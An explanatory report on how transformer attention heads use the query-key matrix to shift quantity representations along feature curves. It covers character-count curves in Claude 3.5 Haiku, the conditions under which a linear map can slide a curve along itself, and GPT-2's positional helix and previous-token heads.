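# Attention heads that shift representations along a curve: how the query-key matrix does it and how to find such heads

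## How an attention head scores tokens, and how models store a quantity on a curve

An attention head is the part of a transformer language model that carries information from one token of a text (a word or a piece of a word) to another. Many heads select tokens by meaning or grammar, but some select them by quantity. Such a head may give more weight to tokens whose number exceeds the number at the current token by a set amount. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports heads of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model that uses them to detect that a line of text is nearly full. The model represents each of the two numbers as a position on a curve in a high-dimensional space, and the head's weights compare the two curves with a built-in offset. Gurnee and colleagues say that the head "twists" one curve relative to the other.

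### The attention score

A transformer carries a vector at every token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that each layer reads from through a linear projection and writes to by adding its result. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A single attention head works in far fewer dimensions, often 64 or 128. This number is the head dimension, d_head.

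Write x_q for the residual vector at the attending token and x_k for the vector at a token it might attend to. The head multiplies x_q by a weight matrix W_Q to get a query, and x_k by a matrix W_K to get a key. The score is the dot product of the two, divided by the square root of the head dimension:

score = (W_Q x_q) · (W_K x_k) / √d_head = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k / √d_head, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

The softmax function then turns the scores of all available tokens into weights. It exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

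The right-hand form of the score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of x_q and x_k when the other is fixed. This makes heads tractable to study, because if x_q and x_k are each a sum of parts, the score is a sum over pairs of parts, one from each token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* to break a score into contributions from pairs of features. Researchers can use the same step to work out how much of a score comes from the interaction between the number at one token and the number at another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues caution that the breakdown explains only the score, and that the attention a token receives also depends on the scores of all the tokens it competes with.

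W_QK has as many rows and columns as the residual stream has dimensions, but its rank is at most d_head because queries and keys have only d_head dimensions. With a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and a head dimension of 128, at least 3,968 independent directions at the attending token have no effect on the score. That leaves up to 128 dimensions, easily enough for a curve that spans about six.

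### What the score does and does not depend on

W_Q and W_K enter the score only through their product. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, states that for any invertible d_head by d_head matrix S, replacing W_Q with S W_Q and W_K with the inverse transpose of S times W_K leaves every score the same. The best-known special case, noted in the exercises that the Transformer Circuits Thread published alongside the framework, is rotating queries and keys together. Every invertible S is allowed only in a head without rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on token position. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that RoPE leaves a much smaller set of changes that preserve the scores.

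So describing a head as "twisting" one curve is meaningful only relative to the other curve. Suppose W_Q turns the curve of one quantity by 30 degrees while W_K leaves the other curve where it was. An equivalent head leaves the first curve alone and turns the second by 30 degrees the other way. Cosine similarities between queries and keys need some care for the same reason. A shared rotation preserves them, but a general S changes the lengths of the vectors and can change the cosines too, even though it preserves every dot product.

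Adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of each softmax fraction by the same factor, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem that differences between scores fully determine attention. Any term that depends only on the attending token is the same for every candidate and so cancels. Morrow uses this to show that adding a constant vector to all keys has no effect. Adding a constant vector to the queries contributes a term that varies from key to key and so does not cancel. In a table of scores with one row per query value, raw scores can therefore be compared within a row but not between rows.

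The score also determines only where the head attends. Two other matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what the head writes after attending, and their product forms the OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which they run a model once to record its attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns frozen. The second run doesn't need the query-key weights.

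A head "shifts" a curve in the sense that its score peaks where the two quantities differ by some amount. This shift in W_QK doesn't itself move anything in the residual stream, because the query and key exist only inside the head. The difference affects later layers only through the head's output, which changes as its attention moves towards or away from a token.

### Feature curves

Language models track many quantities, such as ages, temperatures, dates and the number of characters since the last line break. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, defines a feature using a continuous map that gives each value of the quantity its own point in activation space. This is more general than the definition in early interpretability work, which mostly treated a feature as a single direction, either present or absent, and so described quantities poorly. Under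 Modell's definition, the points form a curve if the values form an interval, and a loop if the values form a circle. Either can bend through many dimensions, but a single number is enough to specify a position on it.

Such a shape is usually called a manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that they use the word partly by convention and partly in hope, since it is still an open question whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition. The term "feature curve" assumes less. It means the path that a model's average activations trace as a quantity varies.

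Gurnee and colleagues used a simple method to find such a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrapped prose at fixed widths, ran it through the model, and grouped the tokens by the number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. They then averaged the residual vectors after layer 2 within each group, which gave 150 vectors, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the points spread out most. The first six directions captured 95% of the variance, and in the first three the points form a curve that looks like a helix.

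Averaging relies on an assumption, which in Modell's version is that an activation is the sum of the point on the curve for the quantity and a vector for everything else in the context. If everything else varies independently of the quantity, the average of that vector is the same for every value, and subtracting the overall mean removes it. But if long lines come mostly from computer code, for example, the averages for high counts will also include some of the representation of code. Rewrapping the same prose at many widths greatly reduces this problem but can't eliminate it, because a count of 140 can only occur in a wide line.

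Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for a model to store a count on a bent curve rather than as a length along one direction. The first is resolution. To keep 150 values distinguishable along a ray, the largest would need a very long vector, whereas a bent curve can separate them with vectors of similar length. The second follows from the bilinear form. If both tokens store their numbers i and k along single directions, the score is a constant times i times k. For a given i, it rises or falls steadily with k, so it can't peak at a k slightly larger than i.

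Experiments also suggest that models use these curves. Bhalla and colleagues found curves for temperatures, ages and days of the week in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved activations from the average for one value, such as Wednesday, towards the average for another, such as Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. Modell found a curve for the release years of songs, films and books in Llama 2 7B, and pushing activations along it influenced which year the model gave.

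### Probes and sparse features as descriptions of the same curve

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a quantity from activations. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. This fit doesn't establish that the count lies along a straight axis, because a curve can wind through several dimensions and still advance steadily along one of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also trained a classifier with 150 outputs, one per count. Each output has its own weight vector, and these vectors also trace a curve, with six principal components capturing 82% of their variance. The classifier's typical error was about five characters. Each output responds most strongly near its own count and more weakly in bands further away, a pattern Gurnee and colleagues call ringing.

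A probe's weight vector for the count 42 gives a direction for reading the value from the activations, whereas the average activation at 42 gives the location where the model represents it. Modell's method treats reading and encoding separately. It first finds functions of the quantity that a linear readout of the activations can predict well, then regresses the activations on those functions to find the directions that encode them. He proves that, under his additive model, these functions serve as coordinates for the curve. This is a good reason to expect probes and averages to agree on the curve's overall shape, though not on every detail.

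Sparse features also describe the curve. These are directions that a dictionary-learning method, such as a sparse autoencoder, finds without labels, and each is active on only a few inputs. Gurnee and colleagues found ten whose activity depends smoothly on the character count. One is active when the count is roughly between 35 and 55, another between 45 and 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. For most counts, two of the features are active at once. Adding up the active features closely reproduces the curve of averages, with slight kinks near the feature directions.

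The line count, where ten features cover 150 values neatly, is probably a favourable case. Gurnee and colleagues report that dictionaries of different sizes learned very similar ranges for this count. But across several quantities and in synthetic data, Bhalla and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders tend to break a curve into fragments, with redundant features covering some stretches and features of mixed meaning covering others. A family of sparse features is a good way to notice that a curve exists, but averages or probes seem safer for measuring what a head does to it, because they supply one vector for every value.

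### Offsets and their signs

The *query curve* is the feature curve of the quantity at the attending token, and the *key curve* is the feature curve of the quantity at the tokens it might attend to. The head's weights give a score for each pair of points, one from each curve, and the table of these scores is the *offset map*. For a given query value, the *offset* is the key value with the highest score minus the query value. The offset is meaningful only if both quantities have the same unit.

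Take an invented case. A book opens with a table of contents, and each entry carries its chapter number. The model is now reading chapter 4, so the attending token carries the number 4. Three heads score the entries as follows:

| Head | Ch. 1 | Ch. 2 | Ch. 3 | Ch. 4 | Ch. 5 | Ch. 6 | Ch. 7 | Offset | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | **3** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | aligning |
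| B | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | **3** | 2 | +2 | shifting |
| C | 1 | 2 | **3** | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | counter-shifting |

Head A attends most to the entry for the current chapter, head B to the entry two chapters ahead, and head C to the entry for the previous chapter. When the model reaches chapter 5, all three peaks should move up by one chapter.

Offsets in this report are key minus query, so a positive offset means the head favours a larger number than the one at the attending token. This matches Gurnee and colleagues, who write that their head aligns a character count i with a line width slightly greater than i. They show one head of each type: one keeps the two curves aligned, one matches counts with larger widths, and one does the opposite. When the quantity is token position, a head that attends to the previous token has an offset of −1, so it is counter-shifting. "Clockwise" and "counterclockwise"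 are poor substitutes for these signs, because principal component analysis leaves the direction of each axis arbitrary, and flipping one axis reverses the apparent turn.

A single row of the table cannot establish an offset. Suppose head A also had a bias toward later entries that added 1.5 points per chapter, whatever the model was reading. When the model was at chapter 4, the head's scores would then peak at chapter 7, an apparent offset of +3. When the model reached chapter 5, the peak would still be at chapter 7, so the apparent offset would shrink to +2. Comparing rows distinguishes a shifting head, whose offset stays roughly the same as the query value changes, from a head that always scores the same entry highest.

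A researcher can easily lose preferences of this kind by subtracting the overall mean from both curves before computing the map, as principal component analysis does. Multiplying out the bilinear form shows that this drops three terms. Softmax would have cancelled two of them anyway, but it does not cancel the third, which is the mean query vector acting on the key curve. The centred map isolates how the two quantities interact, but its peaks may not be the peaks of the scores that the model computes.

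## When a linear map can slide a curve along itself

A head with a constant offset pairs each value of one quantity with a value of the other that lies a fixed distance further along. It must do this with the same matrix at every value, whether 20 or 120. If the values lie on a circle, a single rotation shifts them all by the required distance. Most other curves allow no exact solution, so the shape of a feature curve limits what a head can do with it.

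### One circle

Suppose that both quantities use the same circle, with the value i at the angle ωi:

v(i) = (cos ωi, sin ωi)

A rotation by the angle ωd, written R(ωd), moves every point d values along, so R(ωd) v(i) = v(i + d). Let W_Q apply this rotation and let W_K leave the keys alone. Then W_QK is the transpose of R(ωd), and apart from the factor 1/√d_head the score is

score(i, k) = v(i + d) · v(k) = cos(ω(k − i − d))

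A cosine is largest where its argument is zero, so the score peaks at k = i + d for every query value i. Transposing W_QK changes the sign of d, so the score becomes cos(ω(k − i + d)) and peaks at k = i − d. On a shared circle, two heads that shift by the same amount in opposite directions therefore have matrices that are transposes of each other.

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, which transposition leaves unchanged, and an antisymmetric part, whose sign transposition flips. For the rotation, the addition formula for cosines separates the two:

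cos(ω(k − i − d)) = cos(ωd) cos(ω(k − i)) + sin(ωd) sin(ω(k − i))

The first term comes from the symmetric part and peaks at k = i for any shift d of less than a quarter turn. The second term comes from the antisymmetric part and alone determines the direction of the shift. It is zero at k = i and, for positive d, rises towards larger keys, so adding it moves the peak from i to i + d.

The antisymmetric part can be small even in a head that clearly shifts. If the circle has a period of 200 values and the offset is 5, then ωd is 9 degrees, with a cosine of 0.99 and a sine of 0.16. The split separates alignment from shifting cleanly only when the two quantities share a circle. If they lie on different curves, W_QK has to map one curve onto the other as well as shift along it, and its symmetric part need not correspond to alignment at all. In trained models, the two curves are rarely identical.

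### Three circles in six dimensions

A single cosine has a broad peak. With a period of 200, a key that is 20 values away from the peak still scores 0.81 out of 1. A model can sharpen the peak by storing the same value on further circles that go round two and three times as fast:

v(i) = (cos ωi, sin ωi, cos 2ωi, sin 2ωi, cos 3ωi, sin 3ωi), with ω = 2π/200

These are the first three harmonics of the period. A shift of d values now means turning the circles by ωd, 2ωd and 3ωd, which for d = 5 is 9, 18 and 27 degrees. One six-by-six matrix with three rotation blocks on its diagonal does all of this. If e = k − i − d is the distance from the peak, the score is

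score = cos(2πe/200) + cos(4πe/200) + cos(6πe/200)

| Distance from the peak, e | 0 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One circle | 1 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.59 | −1 |
| Three circles | 3 | 2.83 | 0.81 | −1 | 0.05 | −1 |

At a distance of 20, both scores are 0.81, which is only about a quarter of the three-circle maximum. The three-circle score falls to half its maximum about 16 values from the peak, compared with 33 for one circle. Very close to the peak, each circle's contribution drops in proportion to the square of its frequency, so the three-circle score drops 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 times as much as the one-circle score.

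The drawback is the bump at 70. The score falls to about −1.32 at a distance of 41, rises to slightly above zero near 71 and falls again, an oscillation known as ringing. Each cosine averages zero over a full lap, so a tall, narrow peak requires low scores elsewhere, and three frequencies are too few to make those low scores flat.

Ringing does little harm to attention because the softmax gives little weight to keys that score well below the peak. If a head used the unscaled scores in the table, a key at distance 70 would get about 5% of the weight of a key at the peak. If all scores were ten times larger, its weight would be negligible, while a key at distance 5 would still get 18% of the peak's weight. Gurnee and colleagues also attribute their heads' tolerance of these bands to the softmax.

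A head can also damp the ringing, because its matrix can shrink each circle as well as turn it. Multiplying the three circles by 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 reduces the trough-to-bump height from about 32% of the full range of scores to about 7%, while the half-height distance grows only from 16 to 19. The strength of the bands in an offset map therefore depends on both the head and the curve. The curve also changes with depth. Gurnee and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the similarities between character-count probes become more sharply peaked over the first four layers and the secondary bands rise, as expected if later layers add curvature.

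### Which curves slide exactly

Call a curve v slidable if for every distance d there is a matrix A(d) such that

v(t + d) = A(d) v(t) for every t

The matrix may depend on how far the point moves but not on where it starts. In *Actionable Neural Representations*, Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022) impose the same condition on the brain's code for position, reasoning that a step north should mean the same thing everywhere.

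Sliding by d and then by c is the same as sliding by d + c, so A(d + c) = A(c) A(d) on the space the curve spans. If the curve is smooth, A(d) must be a matrix exponential, exp(dL), for one fixed matrix L. Then v(t) = exp(tL) v(0), so L and the starting point v(0) determine the entire curve.

Each coordinate of such a curve is a linear combination of terms e^(λt), possibly multiplied by powers of t, where λ is an eigenvalue of L. If an eigenvalue has a non-zero real part, its term grows without limit in one direction or the other, and so do powers of t. A curve that stays bounded in both directions can therefore contain only sines and cosines, which come from purely imaginary eigenvalues, and possibly a constant. Dorrell and colleagues arrive at this form, a constant vector plus a sine and a cosine for each of a limited number of frequencies. Each frequency takes up two dimensions, so six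 dimensions hold at most three frequencies.

So a bounded slidable curve is a sum of circles, up to a linear change of coordinates that may stretch the circles into ellipses. The stretching doesn't hinder a head, because W_Q and W_K can undo it. The sinusoidal position encodings in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, have this form by design.

Work on position encodings reaches the same answer from slightly different assumptions. In *Encoding word order in complex embeddings*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) consider one complex coordinate whose positions start at zero and only increase. They prove that if the coordinate stays bounded and a shift multiplies it by a fixed number, it must equal z₂ times z₁ to the power of the position, with |z₁| at most 1. This allows an inward spiral, which would grow without bound only at negative positions. Spirals are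 therefore possible for a count that starts at 1, though later values would have shorter vectors and be harder to tell apart.

Schenck, Reid and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning the RoPEs* that if a smooth family of matrices makes the comparison between two positions depend only on their difference, then its members are exponentials of skew-symmetric matrices (matrices whose transpose is their negative). After a change of basis, each family consists of independent rotations in separate planes, as in RoPE. *A Circular Argument* (2025) gives a short proof for a single generator, using the fact that skew-symmetric matrices have only imaginary or zero eigenvalues.

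### Why most curves do not

Most curves are not sums of a few circles. Suppose we want a matrix that sends each of 150 points in six dimensions to the next. Its 36 entries would have to satisfy 894 equations, six for each of the 149 steps, so usually no such matrix exists. The difficulty comes from the low dimension, because such a matrix would always exist if the 150 vectors were linearly independent, which requires at least 150 dimensions.

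Gurnee and colleagues describe a physical model of ringing in which 100 points on a sphere attract their near neighbours and repel all others until they settle into a rippled loop. The loop has the right kind of similarity pattern, but Gurnee and colleagues note that for generic high-curvature curves like this one, no linear map slides the curve along itself. Ripples and ringing in a feature curve are therefore not evidence that a head can shift it.

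They then give a construction that does slide. It starts from an ideal of n unit vectors in a loop, each similar to its near neighbours and orthogonal to the rest. The table of their similarities, X, is a circulant matrix, meaning that each row repeats the row above moved one place along. The construction has four steps:

1. Take the matrix square root of X. Its columns are n vectors in n dimensions whose dot products are exactly the entries of X.
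2. Keep only the few eigenvectors of X with the largest eigenvalues and project the n vectors onto the space that they span. This is the best approximation to X in that number of dimensions.
3. The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are sines and cosines, and its eigenvalues are the Fourier coefficients of the similarity profile. The projection therefore drops the smallest Fourier coefficients. Cutting off the Fourier series of a narrow peak produces ringing.
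4. Moving all n coordinates one place along sends each vector to the next. This shift commutes with X, so it also commutes with the projection, and its restriction to the small space sends each projected vector to the next one. Applying it d times gives an offset of d.

The last two steps use general facts about circulant matrices. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) gives a compact proof of them. A matrix commutes with every cyclic shift exactly when its entries depend only on the difference between row and column, and all such matrices share the same wave-like eigenvectors. An offset map on a closed loop has this structure if it is constant along its diagonals.

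The eigenvectors come in pairs, one sine and one cosine with equal eigenvalues, except for the constant and, when n is even, the fastest alternating wave. The cut in the fourth step has to keep both members of a pair or neither, because otherwise the shift would carry vectors out of the retained space. The illustration by Gurnee and colleagues keeps five dimensions, enough for the constant and two full pairs. A sixth dimension would add only one member of the next pair.

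Gurnee and colleagues fitted Fourier components to the character-count curve and found that they explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components. Principal components explain as much variance as that number of components can, so the curve is close to a sum of circles. But explained variance tests sliding only indirectly, because a modest residual could be concentrated at a few character counts, where the shift would then fail.

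A head can also have a steady offset without an exact slide. It only needs the right key to win in each row of the offset map, and that is a set of inequalities, which are much easier to satisfy than equations. Even the demand that the whole attention pattern should move unchanged is weaker than it looks. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) shows that when a rotation R acts on all tokens, the pattern stays the same if

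xᵢᵀ (R B Rᵀ − B)(xⱼ − xₖ) = 0

for every query i and every pair of keys j and k, where B is the score matrix. Only differences between scores in the same row have to survive the rotation.

### Straight lines and parabolas

Sliding is not sufficient either, because a straight line slides along itself but gives a score with no peak between the ends of the range. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (d, 1) sends the point (1, t) to (1, t + d). The dot product of the shifted query (1, i + d) with a key (1, k) is then 1 + (i + d)k, which lacks such a peak, as does the score for numbers stored along single directions.

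If the query and key representations each lie on a straight line, the score is linear in k with slope c + fi, where c and f are constants. The slope can change sign at most once as i grows, so the highest-scoring key can switch from one end of the range to the other, but it cannot stay slightly above i.

Keys on the circle all have the same length, unlike keys on the line. When keys have equal length, a copy of one key has its largest dot product with that key. Rescaling the vectors might therefore make the line work too. Transformers usually rescale the residual vector to a standard length before attention, and if the vector held only (1, k), this would bend the line into an arc, which can produce a peak. The benefit is limited, however. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a ray projected onto a sphere covers an angle of at most π, so 150 values would be crowded together. The count is also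 only part of the residual vector, and when that part is small, rescaling the whole vector hardly bends the line.

Keys can also have very different lengths and still produce an exact peak. Let the key for k be (k, k²) and the query for i be (2(i + d), −1). Then

score = 2(i + d)k − k² = (i + d)² − (k − i − d)²

The term (i + d)² depends only on the query, so the softmax cancels it. The remaining terms form a downward parabola in k that peaks at i + d. The query is linear in i, so only the key curve has to bend. There is no ringing, and over a long range of keys the attention weights form a bell curve of the same width for every i.

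A parabola's second coordinate gets large, reaching 22,500 for values up to 150, or about 5,600 if we count from the middle of the range. The peak also depends on a fine balance between two large terms. If the weight on k² is 1% too high, a peak that should be at 150 moves to about 148.5. Rescaling the residual vector would upset the balance further if these coordinates made up much of its length. A bounded curve avoids both problems, so it is probably the better choice for a large range, though the problems would be small for five or ten values.

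Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, use the same algebra for images. They describe the displacement δ from a query pixel to a key pixel by three numbers, (|δ|², δ₁, δ₂), and give each head a vector −α(1, −2Δ₁, −2Δ₂). The dot product is

score = −α(|δ − Δ|² − |Δ|²)

which peaks at the displacement Δ. In one dimension, with δ = k − i, this is the parabola above apart from the scale α and terms that do not depend on k. The scale sets the sharpness. Cordonnier and colleagues note that a head attends to exactly one pixel only in the limit of infinite α, but that α = 46 is enough in 32-bit arithmetic.

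They also trained image classifiers with nine such heads per layer, and the heads' centres of attention settled into a grid around the query pixel. This confirms that training can find useful offsets through a quadratic score. The result is weaker evidence about language models, because the architecture gives each head the displacement δ directly. The content weights for queries and keys are zero, so the head never has to compare two stored quantities, and the squared term grows with the distance between pixels rather than with their absolute position. Cordonnier and colleagues say that two numbers would be enough for a sequence, but that they did not test whether heads trained on sequences behave this way.

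### End points and dilation

A character count doesn't wrap round like a circle, but a model can represent it on a loop by using only part of the loop. With a period of 200 and values from 1 to 150, the unused part keeps the two ends apart. For a query value of 1 and an offset of 5, the key 150 scores −0.58 on the three circles. If the period were 150, the same key would be only 6 steps from the peak, going backwards round the loop, and would score 2.57 out of 3, so the head would confuse the start of a line with the end of a very long one.

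To represent a finite region of space, Dorrell and colleagues likewise treat it as part of a much larger loop. As the loop grows, the frequencies that fit a whole number of times around it get closer together, so in the limit any frequency is allowed.

The ends of the range still affect the measured offset. Suppose the largest key is 150 and the head shifts by 5. For a query value of 148, the score should peak at 153, but it peaks at 150 instead because there are no larger keys, so the apparent offset is 2. An average over all rows will therefore underestimate a positive offset unless it leaves out the rows near the top. The same applies to negative offsets and the rows near the bottom.

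Dilation is a different problem. The sparse features for the character count cover wider ranges as the count grows, which suggests that the curve moves more slowly at high counts. In an extreme case, the angle would be proportional to the logarithm of the count. A fixed rotation would then add a constant to the logarithm, which multiplies the count by a constant. If a head attends most to 55 when the query count is 50, it would attend most to 22 when the query count is 20 and to 165 when it is 150. The offset would therefore grow from 2 to 5 to 15 as the query count rises.

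Schenck and colleagues describe the general version of this trick. Any smooth one-parameter family of transformations has canonical coordinates, in which the transformation is a plain shift. A dilated curve may slide exactly in its canonical coordinate and still have no constant offset in characters. A pure rotation can therefore produce an offset that grows smoothly with the query value, and a head whose offset stays constant on a dilated curve must be doing something more complicated.

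### Why text favours curves that nearly slide

Most curves don't slide along themselves under a linear map, so it is surprising that trained models contain some that nearly do. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this to the text. They study word embeddings, which assign each word a vector based on which other words occur near it. In the models they analyse, the vectors depend on a matrix that records how much more often each pair of words appears together than chance would predict. The matrix's leading eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, give the coordinates of the embeddings.

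Karkada and colleagues' central assumption is translation symmetry, which means that how strongly two members of a family such as the months co-occur depends only on the interval between them. January and February, for example, co-occur as strongly as June and July. The months' part of the matrix is then circulant, so the construction described above applies. They prove that the embeddings consist of cosine and sine pairs, one pair per frequency. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the interval, as it roughly does for months and years in Wikipedia, the low frequencies have the largest amplitudes, which explains why the first two principal components show a circle and later ones show ripples.

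Families with two ends, such as historical years, need a separate theorem. Their frequencies are no longer whole multiples of a basic one, and each appears only once, as either a sine or a cosine. A rotation needs both, because shifting sin(kx) requires adding some cos(kx). If the curve has no cos(kx) coordinate, a head can only approximate it from coordinates at neighbouring frequencies, and the approximation tends to be worst near the ends.

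So for open-ended quantities, such as character counts, the theorem predicts approximate sliding at best. It is also consistent with the parabola. When correlations extend over the whole range, the first two coordinates approach sin(πx/2) and cos(πx), with x running from −1 to 1. They trace a parabola because cos(πx) = 1 − 2 sin²(πx/2). A head that reads an open-ended curve may get part of its peak from this bend rather than from a rotation.

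The symmetry in the statistics doesn't have to be exact. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between months from the matrix and still recovered the circle with the months in the right order, using 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and enough such words fix the order of the months.

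*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument from shifts to any finite or compact group of symmetries. A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as moving every month forward by some number of places. If every transformation in the group leaves the co-occurrence statistics unchanged, the embeddings are built from the group's irreducible representations, which are the smallest blocks of matrices that multiply the way the transformations combine. For the twelve months, the blocks give concentric circles. Moving forward one month rotates the embedding around each circle by a multiple of 30 degrees, and the radii depend on the statistics.

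If the model has kept whole blocks, every symmetry of the statistics acts on the embeddings as a linear map, because the blocks multiply as the transformations combine. In a Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens, Storan and colleagues found that the interval between two months explains 87% of the variance in their co-occurrence. The embeddings advanced by a median of 31 degrees per month on the first circle and 66 on the second, compared with 30 and 60 under exact symmetry. A single rotation would therefore shift the months well on the first circle and less precisely on the second.

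Both sets of theorems are about word embeddings and don't extend to the attention heads. The predicted shapes also appear in language model activations, but Storan and colleagues acknowledge that applying the theorems there rests on an empirical premise. Character counts require a further step, because "42 characters since the last line break" is not a word and has no co-occurrence statistics of its own. The model has to compute the count from the lengths of the preceding tokens, and the theorems don't cover that computation.

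They also establish only that a sliding map exists, not that W_QK contains one. A stronger condition on the attention layer itself would constrain the matrix. A layer is equivariant if transforming its inputs transforms its outputs in the same way. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026) proves that if an equivariant layer does more than output a constant, its query-key matrix M satisfies M = g⁻¹Mg for every transformation g in the group. Text statistics don't impose equivariance on a language model, but there is some evidence that training can produce it approximately. *Inherent Trade-offs when Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-head Self-attention* (2026) finds approximate equivariance in the structure of attention layers, though on tasks with known symmetries.

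Even exact equivariance would not determine the offset. Rotations of a circle commute, so the identity, a shift of +5 and a shift of −5 all satisfy M = g⁻¹Mg. Which of these a head learns depends on its role in the rest of the model.

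## GPT-2's positional helix, and previous-token heads that do not rotate it

Token position was the first quantity for which researchers suspected that heads shift representations along a curve. *Attention Is All You Need* encodes position with sines and cosines whose wavelengths run from 2π to 10,000 · 2π tokens. The paper justifies this choice by hypothesizing that a model should easily learn to attend by relative position, because for any fixed k the encoding of position p + k is a linear function of the encoding of p. The experiments don't test this directly, but replacing the sinusoids with learned position vectors barely changed translation quality, from 25.8 to 25.7 BLEU. Either the learned vectors have a similar property, or the model doesn't need it.

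GPT-2 small learns a 768-dimensional vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token embedding at that position before the first layer. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three dimensions explain about 90% of the variance in these vectors, and that the vectors form a helix in those dimensions. Of the nine GPT-2 models he plotted, all but the largest, GPT-2 XL, show a clear helix. The first and last positions are outliers.

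A reader of the post suggested that a head could look back N tokens by applying the same rotation, and perhaps the same translation, at every position. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* makes the same guess about a helix in a much smaller model.

The geometry of GPT-2 Small's position vectors allows a single matrix to shift them all by one position, at least approximately. In *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, Thornton (2026) measured the dot products between these vectors and found that they depend almost entirely on the distance between the positions. If they depended only on distance, vectors 1 to n − 1 would have the same table of dot products as vectors 2 to n. Two lists of vectors with the same dot products differ only by a rotation or reflection, so a single matrix would move each vector to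 the next.

### Blurring the position vectors

A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one, so its behaviour is counter-shifting. If it does this by rotating the helix, the position vectors of neighbouring tokens must differ.

In a follow-up post in August 2023, Yedidia removed those differences. He averaged GPT-2 Small's position vectors in groups of 5, 10 or 20, so that all the tokens in a group had the same vector. No calculation on these vectors alone can pick out one token from its group. Yet the model's output was almost unchanged, and on a prompt that called for repeating the word "apple" it still gave "apple" or a variant a probability above 99%. Performance started to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100. The main previous-token heads, L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11, kept their attention patterns. (L2H2 means head 2 of layer 2, counting from zero.)

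So these heads don't rely on the fine detail of the original position vectors. They could still be rotating something else, because GPT-2 has a second source of information about position: the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly averages over ten tokens at the tenth position and 500 at the 500th, so what it adds to the residual stream differs with position.

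To isolate these traces, Yedidia gave the model prompts consisting of one word repeated 1,024 times. He subtracted the mean from the residual stream, which left vectors that depended only on position, and called them extended positional embeddings. At layer 2 they also form a helix. It lies in nearly the same three-dimensional space as the original helix (the angles between the two spaces are 8 to 10 degrees), but the two helices differ considerably. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) likewise describes early GPT-2 heads as re-encoding the position of the attending token.

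Averaging this later helix in groups of ten just before L2H2 severely damaged the head's attention pattern. L2H2 therefore reads this later helix rather than the one in the position matrix, although the first test alone would have suggested that it reads no helix.

### A slope, a mask and a penalty

If L2H2 rotated the later helix back by one token, each row of its raw scores would peak one token back. The scores that Yedidia plotted look different. Around the current token they rise towards later tokens, including future ones, and they dip at the current token itself. He explains the head's behaviour in three steps:

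1. The query points along the tangent of the helix at the current position, in the direction of increasing position. Nearby keys therefore score higher the later they come.
2. The causal mask removes all future tokens. The current token would now have the highest score.
3. The head gives lower scores to tokens that match the attending token. The current token always matches itself, so it drops out and the previous token wins.

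The third step implies that the head should also penalise the previous token when it is the same word as the current one. Yedidia did find that repeated words disrupt previous-token attention.

The tangent has a simple form on a circle. At position i it is proportional to (−sin ωi, cos ωi), and its dot product with the key (cos ωk, sin ωk) is

score = sin(ω(k − i))

This is the antisymmetric term of a rotated score, without the symmetric term that peaks at k = i. A forward rotation by a quarter turn would give the same score, so on an ideal circle reading the tangent is a rotation, but its angle is unrelated to looking back one token. If the angle were somewhat larger or smaller, the scores would still rise through the current position, and the mask and the penalty would still select the previous token.

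An offset map computed from such a head's weights would be misleading, because it would peak a quarter turn ahead, which looks like a large positive offset, while in use the head attends one token back. For token position, the map's peaks can indicate where the head attends only if the map includes the causal mask.

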